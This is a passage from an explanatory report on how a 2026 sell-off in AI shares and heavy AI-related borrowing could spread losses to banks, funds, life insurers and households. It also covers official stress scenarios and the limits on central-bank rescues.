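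A single fund can also cause large losses at its banks. In 2021 Archegos, a private investment firm, used derivatives to make enormous bets on a few shares. It dealt with several banks, none of which knew how much it had bought through the others. When the shares fell and Archegos could not meet its margin calls, the banks sold the shares and lost more than $10 billion, about $5.5 billion of it at Credit Suisse. The wider market was little affected. A similar bet on AI shares could badly hurt one or two banks without cutting off credit to anyone else.

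### Funds that multiply daily returns

A leveraged exchange-traded fund promises a multiple of the daily return on a share or an index, usually two or three times. Suppose a double fund has 100 of investors' money and owns shares worth 200. If the shares fall by 10%, they are worth 180 and the investors' money falls to 80. The fund now needs only 160 of shares to hold twice the investors' money, so it sells 20 around the end of the day. A triple fund that started with the same 100 would sell 60.

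The sale equals the fund's assets, times the fall, times L × (L − 1), where L is the promised multiple. For a fund that bets on falling prices, L is −1 and the formula again gives a sale of 20. So funds that bet on rising prices and funds that bet on falling prices both sell when the shares fall, whatever their managers think of the shares.

On 14 October, a double fund tied to CoreWeave would have had to sell an amount equal to 31% of its assets. That fund would sell only CoreWeave shares, but a triple fund on the Nasdaq-100 has to reduce its holdings in every company in the index, including the retailer Costco. The Nasdaq Composite, a broader index, fell by 5.5% on 5 November, as The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). A triple fund on an index that fell that far would sell about a third of its assets.

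These funds deepen market falls on the day, but they are unlikely to start a credit crisis. Their investors cannot lose more than they put in, and the rule that makes the funds sell when prices fall also makes them buy when prices rise, as they did in late November.

### SoftBank

The Japanese technology investor SoftBank is the clearest case of a large company borrowing against AI shares. It has invested $64.6 billion for roughly 13% of OpenAI and values the stake at $99.6 billion, according to Singh's *OpenAI Is SoftBank's Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?*. If OpenAI were worth half as much, SoftBank's paper gain of $35 billion would become a loss of about $15 billion.

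Banks were wary of lending against OpenAI shares alone. SoftBank's first attempt at a $10 billion loan stalled, and in July it offered to guarantee the debt (Stanciuc (2026), *SoftBank revives $10bn OpenAI-backed loan with a new sweetener for lenders*). A guarantee lets the banks claim on SoftBank's other assets if the OpenAI shares are not worth enough to cover the loan. In September around 20 banks committed to a two-year loan of $11.87 billion, more than the $10 billion SoftBank had asked for (Business Standard (2026), *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push*). SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 13% on 14 September, as investors sold shares in AI companies generally (Stanciuc (2026), *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI*).

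Singh reports that safeguards on $10 billion of SoftBank's borrowing depend on its OpenAI shares. These loans equal about a tenth of the value of SoftBank's whole stake, but SoftBank may have pledged only part of it, and lenders normally demand money long before the collateral's value falls to the size of the loan. OpenAI's shares do not trade on an exchange, so no daily price can trigger a demand, but a funding round at a much lower valuation might. The lenders could not sell the shares quickly, so SoftBank would have to raise cash elsewhere.

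SoftBank's most obvious source of cash is Arm, a listed company that designs chips. But SoftBank has already pledged Arm shares for a $25 billion loan facility, according to Insider Monkey's *SoftBank Is Raising $11 Billion for OpenAI*. A bad period for AI that hurt OpenAI's valuation is likely to lower Arm's share price too, so both groups of lenders could ask for money at the same time. SoftBank might then sell assets that have little to do with AI, as it did in 2020. That March, after its own share price plunged, it announced asset sales of up to ¥4.5 trillion (about $41 billion). Over the following months it sold shares in the US phone company T-Mobile and the Chinese retailer Alibaba.

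SoftBank found plenty of buyers in 2020, partly because central banks had calmed the markets, but it might get worse prices in an AI bust. The banks could probably cope, since $11.87 billion shared equally among 20 banks is about $600 million each. OpenAI might suffer more, because it would lose one of its main investors, and SoftBank has promised billions for data centres that OpenAI expects to use.

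### What the 2026 sell-off did to AI debt

In June investors were still keen on AI debt. *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months* (Stan, 2026) reports that the developer Applied Digital sold $1.59 billion of junk bonds at 7% to pay for a data centre that CoreWeave would use. Debt for the same project had cost 10% the previous November. By mid-October investors were less keen. The prices of data centre junk bonds in the table come from EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026), and the fall in the S&P 500 comes from Marketplace's *A falling stock market could put a dent in consumer spending* (2026).

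| Measure | Earlier level | During the sell-off |
|---|---|---|
| Market value of AI suppliers | June 2026 level | $4.2 trillion lower by mid-November |
| Nvidia's market value | Record on 6 October | Nearly $2 trillion lower by mid-November |
| S&P 500 | Recent record | About 5% lower in mid-November |
| Average price of data centre junk bonds | $101 in June | Nearly $95 in mid-October |
| Yield on CoreWeave's unsecured bonds | 9.6% at issue | Above 16% in early November, about 15% in late November |
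| Yearly cost of insuring Oracle's debt | About 0.75% a year earlier | About 3% in late November |
| Average yield on US junk bonds | Lower throughout the previous 18 months | 8.41% on 14 October |

A five-year bond with a 9.6% coupon costs about 82 cents on the dollar when it yields 15%. At that yield, an investor who bought CoreWeave's bonds at issue would lose almost a fifth of the price if they had to sell, but nothing if they could hold the bonds to maturity and CoreWeave paid.

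The annual cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt with a credit default swap passed 10% of the amount insured in October. By late November it was about 12%, by Furman's figures. If bondholders would lose 60% in a default, a price of 12% implies a roughly 63% chance of default within five years, the figure Minevich cites from Reuters. If they would lose 75%, as S&P's estimate for CoreWeave's unsecured notes suggests, the implied chance is about 55%. As with Oracle, both figures probably overstate the risk, but investors clearly think CoreWeave could fail.

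The average data centre junk bond fell by only about 6%. A BDC that had held only these bonds, with one dollar of debt for each dollar of capital, would have lost about 12% of its capital and stayed far below the legal debt limit.

Investors kept buying new AI debt. In November, Morgan Stanley forecast that borrowers worldwide would issue almost $570 billion of AI-related debt in 2026, more than twice the 2025 total. They had issued about $236 billion by the end of May, or $47 billion a month, and would have to average $48 billion a month for the rest of the year to reach the forecast. The bank evidently did not think the sell-off had slowed borrowing much. Issuance of dollar bonds for single projects, many of them data centres, reached $106 billion by mid-October, almost three times the total for 2025.

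Weaker borrowers had to accept worse terms. Volta Infrastructure, a neocloud start-up, ended up paying more than the 11% first discussed on a $5 billion loan after lenders reworked it. The Australian data centre operator Firmus, which Nvidia backs, delayed its listing. CoreWeave is considering investment-grade debt, which it could sell to insurers. This would cost CoreWeave less and give lenders better security, but more of the debt would end up with highly leveraged life insurers.

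Private investors put $239.1 billion into AI companies in the first quarter of 2026, $153.1 billion in the second and $103.3 billion in the third. Two rounds explain much of the decline, though Minevich takes it as a sign that the boom is ending. If the totals include the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in March and the $65 billion that Anthropic raised in May, the other rounds came to about $117 billion, then $88 billion, then $103 billion.

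### Did other investors and borrowers suffer?

If losses on AI shares had forced many investors to sell other shares, the whole market would have dropped. The US market was worth about $80 trillion, so a 5% fall would be $4 trillion, close to what AI suppliers lost. This comparison is rough because the two losses cover different companies and dates, but it suggests that other shares, taken together, changed little. Part of Nvidia's fall may also have had nothing to do with demand for AI, because the company had other problems, including the resignation of its chief executive on 12 November.

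Companies outside AI paid somewhat more to borrow. The average junk bond yield was 8.41% in mid-October, the highest in 18 months, but government bond yields had risen as well. Junk bonds yielded roughly 3 percentage points more than ten-year government bonds, which yielded about 5.3%. In September 2002 the gap was 10.1 points. The recent figure is approximate because most junk bonds mature in less than ten years, but that mismatch is too small to explain the difference from 2002. EconoTimes reports that the true spread was the widest since March, when AI shares were still rising towards their peak.

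CoreWeave paid nearly 10 percentage points more than the government to borrow. The average junk borrower paid 3 points more, even though that average includes AI companies. Lenders therefore seem to have charged more to the companies they were worried about instead of retreating from risky borrowers in general. The evidence is weaker for companies that borrow privately, because their loans have no market price. The continuing withdrawals from BDCs are the nearest thing to forced selling in this episode, but they began early in the year, before AI shares fell, over worries about software loans.

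So neither part of a systemic deleveraging was present on 5 December. Some indebted investors must have received margin calls, but their sales did not noticeably push down other assets. Sound borrowers outside AI could still get credit, although some AI companies could borrow only at very high rates. In November the Fed also judged the banking system sound, but such a general judgement could miss a funding problem at one bank.

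This conclusion could change quickly. AI shares rallied in late November but then fell again. The Nasdaq Composite closed at 24,187 on 4 December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026). That was slightly lower than after the plunge of 5 November. The episode is also weak evidence of what would happen if the whole market fell by a third, because an account that held the broad market and had borrowed the maximum would not face a margin call under the 25% rule until then. Early signs that a broader fall was causing forced sales would be wider credit spreads for ordinary companies, or government bond prices falling on the same days as shares.

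### When shareholders spend less

A fall in shares can also affect other borrowers by reducing spending at shops and restaurants and on building work. People who feel poorer spend less, even if no lender has asked them for money. Economists call this the wealth effect and measure it in cents of yearly spending for each dollar of wealth gained or lost.

Shares make up 31% of US households' net worth, up from 26% in 2000, according to Econbrowser's *Equities Held by Households, 2000 and Now* (2026). It uses an estimate by the economists Beach, Gamber and Moran that households change their spending by 2.6 cents for each dollar of wealth they gain or lose, down from 3.4 cents in 2000. The economists attribute the decline partly to the concentration of wealth among the rich, who change their spending less for each dollar.

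Other estimates range from 1 to 5 cents. Furman argued in November that a crash would not have a huge effect on consumers, because they had not increased their spending much while shares were rising. In *Mysteries of the AI Bubble*, Baker (2026) reports Furman's figure as 1 cent and prefers the conventional 3 cents. Ma (2025) gives a high estimate of 5 cents, up from less than 2 in 2010. The table applies each figure to two losses, about what shareholders lost in the first week of November and the larger loss that Baker estimates for a 30% fall in the market.

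| Cut in yearly spending per dollar lost | After a $3 trillion loss ($ billion) | After a $24 trillion loss ($ billion) | Larger cut as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent (Furman) | 30 | 240 | 0.7% |
| 2.6 cents (Econbrowser) | 78 | 624 | 1.9% |
| 3 cents (Baker) | 90 | 720 | 2.2% |
| 5 cents (Ma) | 150 | 1,200 | 3.6% |

None of the cuts in the first column would cause a recession. Americans spend about $22.5 trillion a year, and their spending grew by 2.5%, or more than $500 billion, in the year to September. The economist Menzie Chinn concludes in Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) that the wealth effect of the autumn's losses would not shrink the economy on its own, though disorderly markets could also frighten people into spending less. An end to the building boom might do less harm than its size suggests, because much of the equipment is imported and those imports would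 fall too.

Recent gains also provide a cushion. *AI wealth effect* (Peck and Phillips, 2026) cites Fed data showing that households' share holdings rose by $10.71 trillion in the second quarter of 2026 alone. Even if US households had borne the whole $4.2 trillion loss on AI suppliers, it would have undone less than half of that gain. In the second quarter of 2022, their holdings fell by $7.78 trillion and no recession followed, but many families still had savings from the pandemic at that time.

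The larger loss is more worrying. Baker thinks that a $720 billion cut in spending, together with a collapse in AI investment, would almost certainly cause a recession. The figure is somewhat too high for the United States, because foreigners own some of the shares, and the cut would probably take several years to arrive in full, because people adjust their spending slowly. Even so, Mitra and Rapach (2026), in *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, projected that falls of 25%, 35% and 50% in the S&P 500 would lead to cuts in consumption that were "sizable by historical standards".

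Mitra and Rapach find that spending has become more sensitive to the share market, while Beach, Gamber and Moran find that it now responds less to each dollar of share wealth. Both findings can be right because households own far more in shares than they used to. A 10% fall in share prices now reduces their wealth by many more dollars, so it can lower total spending by more even if spending falls by less for each dollar lost.

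Furman's low estimate is based on consumption's share of the economy. If higher share prices had made people spend much more, that share should be unusually large, and it is not. Baker suggests that people may have spent their gains on expensive houses, which official statistics count as investment. Since the pandemic, the cost of buying a house has risen about 20% more than the cost of renting one. Baker estimates that this extra cost comes to $530 billion a year, or 1.6% of GDP. Adding it to consumption would bring the wealth effect much closer to 3 cents. Baker calls the idea speculative, and the estimate does not show that share gains paid for the houses. Low mortgage rates in 2020 and 2021 are another likely cause of the high prices.

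### From lower spending to defaults

The people who lose most in a share crash are wealthy and seldom default on their own debts. The companies that sell to them are more likely to default. For example, a restaurant chain with sales of 100 and costs of 90 has 10 left to cover debt payments of 8, a coverage ratio of 1.25. If it cannot quickly cut half of its costs but cuts the rest in proportion to sales, a 3% fall in sales lowers the ratio to about 1.04. A 5% fall lowers it to 0.91, and the chain can no longer pay its lenders in full out of income.

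Most estimates imply that a 30% share crash would reduce the average company's sales by less than 5%. But expensive restaurants, hotels and car dealers would do worse than average, and workers who lost their jobs would then spend less. Those workers are more likely than wealthy shareholders to miss payments on car loans and credit cards. Banks and private credit funds would therefore lose money on loans that looked unrelated to AI when they made them.

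This would take months or years, which gives lenders time to build up reserves. Households are also in a stronger position than in 2008. Their debt has fallen from about 98% of GDP to 66%, and debt payments take 11% of their income, down from 16%. Missed payments have risen from unusually low levels to about normal.

The Banque de France (2026) warned in June that tighter credit and falling confidence could amplify a cut in US consumption. For example, a bank that has lost money on AI loans might refuse to renew the restaurant chain's loan when the chain's coverage ratio falls to 1.04, even though the chain can still pay. Baker expects falling AI shares to weaken the housing market too, by driving away buyers of expensive houses and forcing some owners to sell. After the telecom bust, rising house prices helped families keep spending and protected banks' mortgage loans. If house prices fell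 this time, families would have less to borrow against, and banks would face losses on mortgages as well as on business loans.

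## What do official scenarios predict, and could authorities contain the damage?

Official scenarios mostly predict that an AI bust would slow the world economy without bringing down the banking system. They cover investment funds and life insurers less well, although these hold much of the riskier AI debt. Defaults on the scale of the telecom bust could cost lenders roughly $200 billion to $350 billion. US banks could absorb those losses, but US life insurers would be in serious trouble if they bore most of them. Central banks could still lend to calm a panic, but high inflation leaves them less room to cut interest rates than they had in 2001.

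### The IMF's AI scenario

The IMF's October *World Economic Outlook* includes a scenario in which companies unwind their AI investments. By 2028, global output would be up to 0.4 percentage points lower, investment 1.3 points lower and consumption 0.6 points lower, according to 葛's *IMF答一财* (2026). In a world economy of roughly $120 trillion, 0.4% is about $500 billion a year. The IMF otherwise expects global growth of 3.4% in 2027, according to 金融界's *IMF报告警告全球经济与金融风险* (2026). Even if the whole loss came in that one year, the world economy would still grow by about 3%.

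Some countries would do much worse than the average. The IMF expects the heaviest share losses in Asia's richer markets, which move most closely with AI shares. Share prices in Britain and the euro area follow AI shares less closely, but investors there bought many US AI shares between 2022 and 2026 and would lose money on them.

Athanasios Vamvakidis, a deputy director at the IMF, said the damage could come in two rounds. In the first, technology shares might fall without pulling down other shares, many of which rose little in the boom. In the second, lower investment and household spending would hurt companies outside AI, credit spreads would widen, and investors would cut their riskier holdings. This second round would be much closer to a systemic deleveraging. The sell-off of autumn 2026 has looked like the first round.

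The IMF sees debt growing at AI companies, at hedge funds that invest in them, and among small investors who borrow to buy AI shares. Stan reported that hedge funds' gross share positions plus margin loans now equal about 15% of advanced economies' GDP. A gross figure adds bets on falling prices to bets on rising ones, so it overstates what the funds would lose in a crash, but both kinds of bet can require a fund to raise cash quickly.

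### What the bank stress tests cover

A stress test estimates how much capital banks would have left after an imagined recession or market crash. World Socialist Web Site's *IMF report details a financial system with rising risks and vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes the IMF's finding that the world's banks would keep adequate capital overall in an "AI-led correction scenario". But in the IMF's adverse scenario, banks with 22% of global bank assets would fall below regulatory limits, up from 18% a year earlier. The website, a Marxist outlet hostile to the IMF, mocks it for calling these banks "pockets of weakness", and this criticism is fair given their share of global assets.

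A bank below its minimum capital requirement can still be solvent, but it may have to lend less. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and capital of 10, and must keep capital of at least 8% of its assets. A loss of 3 leaves it with assets of 97 and capital of 7. If it cannot raise capital, it has to shrink its assets to 87.5, a cut of about 10%. If banks with 22% of the world's bank assets all did this, total bank assets would fall by about 2%, and some of the borrowers who lost credit would have no connection with AI.

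The Federal Reserve's 2025 stress test assumed a much larger shock, in which US share prices halved, house prices fell by a third and unemployment reached 10%. The 22 banks in the test lost more than $550 billion, but all stayed above their minimum capital requirements. The test also assumed that short-term interest rates would fall almost to zero, which would raise the value of the bonds that banks own. This makes the result less reassuring now that long-term rates have risen and banks have large unrealised losses on fixed-rate assets.

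The Bank of England's 2025 test is closer to present conditions because it combined a recession with high interest rates.

| Scenario | Assumed shock | Projected result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF economic scenario, 2026 | Companies unwind AI investment | Global output up to 0.4 points lower by 2028 | Which lenders lose money |
| IMF bank test, 2026 | Adverse global scenario | Banks with 22% of assets fall below capital limits | Losses at funds and insurers |
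| Federal Reserve bank test, 2025 | Shares fall by 50% and unemployment reaches 10% | Losses above $550 billion, with all 22 banks above the minimum | A recession in which interest rates stay high |
| Bank of England bank test, 2025 | British output falls by 5% and the Bank's interest rate reaches 8% | Main capital ratio falls from 14.5% to 11% | A slump centred on AI |

None of these tests shows what happens if banks, insurers and funds all try to sell the same debt. A plan that looks sensible for one firm can fail if the others are selling too, because there may be too few buyers. In 2025 the Fed examined part of this problem in a separate analysis in which five large hedge funds fail. The Bank of England has started an exercise in which it asks private equity and private credit firms, as well as banks and insurers, how they would respond to a severe recession. It plans to publish the results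 in early 2027.

US banks' loans to nonbank financial firms grew by 18% in 2026 and their exposure to private equity and private credit by 30%, according to the IMF. The IMF judges that these exposures are not a systemic risk on their own, but could cause meaningful losses in a severe downturn. Vamvakidis and Wu describe another way trouble could spread through private credit. Funds that lend directly to companies have promised some borrowers money on demand. If credit tightened, worried borrowers would draw that money just when the funds were short of cash themselves. The funds might then refuse other companies that needed credit more.

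### Did the BIS compare AI with 2008?

In June Constantin reported a BIS warning that an AI bust could disrupt credit markets as badly as the 2008 crisis, but the comparison with 2008 is in Constantin's words. In the sentence that follows, the BIS warns more mildly that disappointing returns could "turn the capex boom into a protracted investment bust", with possible effects on financial conditions.

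Five months earlier, Aldasoro and colleagues had written in a BIS bulletin that the risks to the economy and financial stability "appear moderate". They added that the boom could last only if AI companies met high earnings expectations. The bulletin's views are not necessarily those of the BIS. The two documents are compatible, because an unlikely outcome can still do great damage. AI companies also borrowed a great deal more between January and June.

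The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* also simulates AI's effects on growth, wages and interest rates to 2060. In one version, the "demand bottleneck", the technology works but demand is too low to justify building more capacity, so productivity stalls. This matters to lenders because a data centre could run excellent AI models and still earn too little to repay its debt. A simulation over such a long period cannot show which borrowers would default in the next two years.

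The ECB's warnings focus on what could trigger a fall in share prices and how it might spread. The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026) lists financing problems and competition from cheaper AI models as possible triggers. The ECB also says that circular financing makes the real demand for AI hard to gauge. If some of that demand turned out to come from AI companies' own investors, share prices could fall quickly, even if the technology hadn't changed.

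An ECB staff blog went further and called a correction likely even if AI succeeds, because profits would probably fall short of investors' hopes. According to *AI market correction is coming, ECB blog predicts*, European households have €440 billion at stake. A 30% fall would cost them about €130 billion. If they cut their spending by 3 cents a year for each euro lost, they would spend only €4 billion less a year. Losses at banks and funds, or a US recession, are therefore a greater risk to Europe than its own households' share losses.

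*美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026) reports that the people the Fed surveyed for its November report mentioned AI more often than any other risk, but thought cyberattacks and unsustainable government debt could do the most damage. It also reports that credit spreads on company bonds were still below their long-run median. Investors were worried about AI, but they were not charging companies in general much extra for risk.

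### Furman against Schmedders

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, and Karl Schmedders, a finance professor at the business school IMD, both think AI investors could lose a lot of money, but they disagree about how far the losses would spread.

Furman blames the 2008 crisis less on falling house prices than on the supposedly safe mortgage securities that backed overnight loans. Furman thinks the AI build-out is more like the house building than the securities. The money for it has come from company profits, shares and long-term loans, with little leverage behind them. Investors already expect some weak AI companies to fail, so a default should not come as a shock.

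Schmedders worries that many separate deals depend on the same few customers. Even a cut in one customer's spending plans could lead investors to mark down all those deals and lenders to stop refinancing data centres, which could turn a slowdown in AI investment into a more serious downturn.

Furman's argument about nervous lenders holds only if their borrowers do not need new money soon. A lender who is nervous before making a loan asks for more collateral and a higher interest rate, which makes the loan safer. But a lender who becomes nervous afterwards may refuse to renew the loan, and Morris and Shin's model shows how this can bring down a borrower that would otherwise have survived.

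If crises start with assets that everyone trusts, as in Furman's test, bonds backed by a hyperscaler's promise deserve more attention. They are a more likely source of a crisis than the debt of struggling neoclouds, which already yields about 15%. Hyperion's bonds yielded only 2.25 percentage points more than US government bonds when they were sold, and life insurers, a natural market for such debt, have assets worth around ten times their capital. Meta would have to become much weaker before those bonds defaulted, so the danger is remote, but it is closer to what went wrong in 2008 than a neocloud bankruptcy would be.

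Schmedders's argument is missing a step between the markdown and the credit crisis, because investors without debts can wait for prices to recover. Markdowns can turn into a crisis only if the holders have borrowed so much that they have to sell, or if borrowers need to refinance before confidence returns.

So the dispute depends largely on facts that regulators could collect:

- How much data centre debt falls due in 2027 and 2028? If most of it lasts until the 2030s, a year without new lending would stop construction but cause few defaults.
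- How much have the less visible private credit funds borrowed, and from which banks? Furman's low leverage figure describes only BDCs, which are a small part of private credit.
- When a hyperscaler cuts its plans, do bonds backed by other tenants also fall? If only its own vehicles' bonds fall, investors are telling good deals from bad ones.
- After the first large neocloud default, do sound companies outside AI pay more to borrow? This would be the most direct evidence of a systemic deleveraging, but it would arrive late.

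The evidence up to early December 2026 favours Furman, since companies outside AI could still borrow at moderate spreads. But no large AI borrower had yet defaulted and no hyperscaler had sharply cut its spending, so the sell-off had not tested Schmedders's argument.

### A rough estimate of lenders' losses

Lenders' losses depend on how much the weaker AI borrowers owe, how much of that debt defaults, and how much the lenders recover. The IMF also separates "core" AI companies from the rest, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI sector wipeout risks global financial contagion, IMF report warns*.

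The Fed counts more than $1.1 trillion of publicly traded debt for advanced computing. Adding the midpoint of the estimates for private credit in data centres gives about $1.3 trillion. Seven large technology companies owed more than $800 billion on their own balance sheets in mid-2026, according to EconoTimes. Subtracting that debt from the total leaves about $500 billion.

The $500 billion is only a rough estimate of weaker borrowers' AI debt. It misses some of that debt because the seven companies borrowed part of their $800 billion for purposes other than AI, and because they include Oracle, whose rating is only two steps above junk. But it also includes bonds like Hyperion's, which a strong company backs. Raising the estimate for weaker borrowers to $800 billion allows generously for the first two problems.

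The telecom bust provides a severe benchmark for the other two numbers. US telecom companies defaulted on about $85 billion of bonds in 2001 and 2002, roughly half of the industry's junk bonds. Bondholders lost about 84% of the defaulted amount. The table compares the losses with the capital of US banks (about $2.5 trillion) and US life insurers (roughly $500 billion).

| Case | Debt ($ billion) | Share that defaults | Loss on defaulted debt | Total loss ($ billion) | Share of US banks' capital | Share of US life insurers' capital |
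|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few failures | 500 | 10% | 50% | 25 | 1% | 5% |
| Widespread neocloud failures | 500 | 30% | 60% | 90 | 4% | 18% |
| Telecom loss rates | 500 | 50% | 84% | 210 | 8% | 42% |
| Telecom loss rates, more weak debt | 800 | 50% | 84% | 336 | 13% | 67% |

The last two columns show what would happen if one group bore the entire loss, which is very unlikely. If US banks, US life insurers and investors without debts each took a third of the $210 billion, the banks would lose about 3% of their capital and the insurers 14%. The insurers as a group would survive, but they would probably buy fewer bonds for a while. An insurer with several times the average exposure could fail.

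The telecom loss rates are probably too high for AI, because many AI lenders have claims on chips, buildings or customer contracts, while many telecom bondholders had no collateral. The Fed notes that chipmakers often guarantee the resale value of chips that a customer has pledged for a loan. But these guarantees, like Nvidia's promise to CoreWeave, would be weakest in a general bust.

The estimate excludes losses that could occur at the same time on more than $500 billion of private loans to software companies, on payments due on leases, and on ordinary loans that would go bad in a recession. As an extreme case, adding the largest loss in the table to the Fed's $550 billion gives $886 billion, or 35% of US banks' capital. This sum counts some losses twice and assigns every AI loss to banks. Even with losses that large, the banks as a group would still be solvent, although many would have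 to cut lending.

The subprime losses showed that a total of this size doesn't rule out a crisis. Reassuringly, though, holders of AI debt have borrowed less than holders of subprime debt had, and mostly for longer terms.

The amount at risk is also growing. Borrowers issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing in 2026 up to October, about five times as much as in all of 2023. If weaker borrowers owed twice as much in two years, every loss in the table would double unless lenders had demanded better security.

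### Can central banks cut interest rates?

During the telecom bust, inflation was low and the Fed cut rates quickly. But the war in the Middle East has now pushed up energy prices, and the IMF expects global inflation of 4.7% in 2026 and 4.1% in 2027. Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026) reports that long-term government bond yields in the euro area are at their highest in two decades. In mid-November, Yicai reported that Wall Street expected the Fed to raise rates twice by early 2027.

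Vamvakidis warned investors not to count on another rescue by governments and central banks. He said governments have little room to spend more, and central banks would keep fighting inflation unless the shock itself pushed prices down. A large AI bust might push prices down, because companies would buy fewer chips and use less electricity, construction workers would lose jobs, and shareholders would spend less.

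The hardest case for central banks may therefore be a medium-sized bust. In the IMF's scenario, global output falls too little to lower inflation much, so central banks would have little reason to cut rates even if some AI lenders were failing. A deep recession would probably lower inflation and make rate cuts easier to justify, but many companies might already have defaulted by then.

Rate cuts also help data centres less if long-term rates stay high. The rate a developer pays on a ten-year loan depends partly on expected inflation and government borrowing. If investors thought the Fed was ignoring inflation, they might demand higher long-term rates after a cut.

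Central banks can, however, calm a panic without giving up on inflation. In 2022 the Bank of England bought bonds when pension funds were in trouble, while it was also raising interest rates. In March 2023, after Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Fed offered banks one-year loans against their bonds at face value, and raised rates later that month. These loans and purchases can give solvent firms more time, but they cannot make a data centre profitable.

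### The limits on the Fed's emergency loans

The Fed lends routinely to banks that offer good collateral. To lend to other businesses, it has to use section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which applies in "unusual and exigent circumstances". In 2008 the Fed used this power to rescue AIG and to help JPMorgan buy Bear Stearns. Congress tightened the rules in 2010:

- The Fed must open a lending programme to a broad group of borrowers. Its own rules require at least five to be eligible, so it cannot design a programme for one company.
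- It may not lend to insolvent borrowers or help a company avoid bankruptcy.
- The Treasury secretary must approve the programme.
- The Fed must take enough collateral to protect taxpayers from losses.

If CoreWeave ran out of money, the Fed could not lend to it the way it lent to AIG. It could support the banks that had lent to CoreWeave, or open a lending programme for many solvent companies that had lost access to credit. The second option would work better in a systemic deleveraging because it would protect sound borrowers without rescuing a failed one.

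The Fed's corporate bond programme of 2020 shows how powerful such support can be. In March of that year, after the pandemic had nearly shut the bond market, the Fed announced that it would buy company bonds, and it later said it could buy up to $750 billion. Credit spreads narrowed and companies sold record amounts of bonds, because investors were willing to buy when they knew the Fed was ready to buy too. The Fed ended up buying only about $14 billion.

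Repeating this in 2027 would be harder. The Treasury had agreed to absorb the programme's first losses with money from Congress. In December 2020 Congress took back most of the unused money and barred the Treasury from using its main reserve fund to support an identical programme. The Fed could design a different programme, but a new loss-absorbing fund might need a vote in Congress, which could take weeks.

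Congress made an exception for TALF, a programme that lends to investors who buy new securitised debt. TALF could in theory help restart the market for data centre securitisations. But it has usually accepted only top-rated securities, so it would do little for a neocloud that needed to refinance junk debt.

### Help for funds and insurers

Most private credit funds cannot borrow directly from a central bank. In a crisis, they would depend on banks, which could borrow from the Fed and lend the money to the funds. But a bank that fears losses on a fund's loans may keep the cash instead. Many life insurers, however, are members of the Federal Home Loan Banks, government-sponsored lenders that let them borrow against mortgages and government bonds.

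In January 2025 the Bank of England opened a facility that can lend directly to pension funds and insurers, with British government bonds as collateral, when the market for those bonds is in severe trouble. In 2022 many pension funds that needed cash sold their bonds into a falling market. With the facility, they could borrow instead. It would not help a fund whose only assets were data centre loans, and lending against those would be much riskier because nobody knows what they would fetch in a crisis.

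Regulators can also relax rules that force sales. In April 2020 the US securities regulator temporarily let BDCs use the pre-pandemic values of some loans when calculating whether they had exceeded their debt limits. Like the waivers for British insurers in 2003, this gave firms time at no immediate cost to taxpayers. It did not change the stricter limits that banks may have written into their loans to BDCs.

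Vamvakidis and Wu would prefer to prevent the problem by making banks hold more capital against loans to AI and private credit, and by limiting how much a bank can lend to each sector. The ECB's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, supports more lending outside banks but wants new rules to go with it, according to Morningstar's *ECB Urges Overhauls to Protect Financial System From AI, Government Debt* (2026).

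Such limits work best while credit is easy. If regulators imposed them during a sell-off, banks might refuse to renew data centre loans and cause the defaults the limits were meant to guard against. Regulators could reduce this danger by applying the rules to new loans first and giving banks several years to adjust.

### Should governments back AI companies?

In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, suggested that the US government could provide a "backstop" for the company's data centre financing. She said a guarantee would lower the cost of borrowing and let the company borrow more for each dollar of equity. After an outcry, Friar said that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop, and Altman said that it neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, promised that there would be "no federal bailout for AI" and argued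 that if one AI company failed, others would take its place.

The main objection to a backstop is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the losses. Suppose a lender thinks an AI company has a 10% chance of default each year and expects to lose 60% of its money in a default. The lender needs about 6 percentage points of extra interest to cover its expected losses. If it believes the government would repay it in half of defaults, it needs only 3 points. On $100 billion of debt, the borrower saves $3 billion a year and can afford to build more, while taxpayers bear the added risk and may receive nothing for it.

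A backstop would also undermine Furman's main reason for optimism, because lenders who expected a rescue would have less reason to be nervous. Even without a signed government guarantee, lenders might charge an AI company less once they believed it was too important to fail.

Supporters of government backing reply that the country needs AI for its economy and security, and that private lenders ignore those benefits. That is a better argument for paying for computing power than for guaranteeing companies' debts. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and servers. A tax credit costs the government money, but it leaves lenders with the risk that a project will fail. If a company goes bankrupt, its chips and buildings remain, and new owners could use them, as new owners kept telecom networks running after 2002.

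A stronger reply is that refusing all help in order to punish reckless AI investors could also hurt ordinary businesses that took no AI risk, if a chain of defaults made banks stop lending to them. A government can reduce moral hazard by setting harsh terms. In 2009 the US Treasury put about $50 billion into the carmaker General Motors, which went through bankruptcy. Its old shareholders lost everything and its bondholders took heavy losses, but the factories stayed open. The Treasury lost more than $10 billion on the investment.

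A similar rescue for an AI company could pay for electricity and staff during a bankruptcy without repaying earlier lenders in full. This would protect customers and keep the computers running while investors still took losses. It would require money from Congress and a quick decision about which services mattered enough to save.

Promises never to rescue anyone are hard to believe when a default could damage the whole financial system. In 2008 the US government let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail, and the panic that followed led to the rescue of AIG within two days. Lenders are more likely to believe that a borrower won't be rescued if banks and insurers have enough capital to survive its failure, which is another reason to limit their AI exposures before a crisis.
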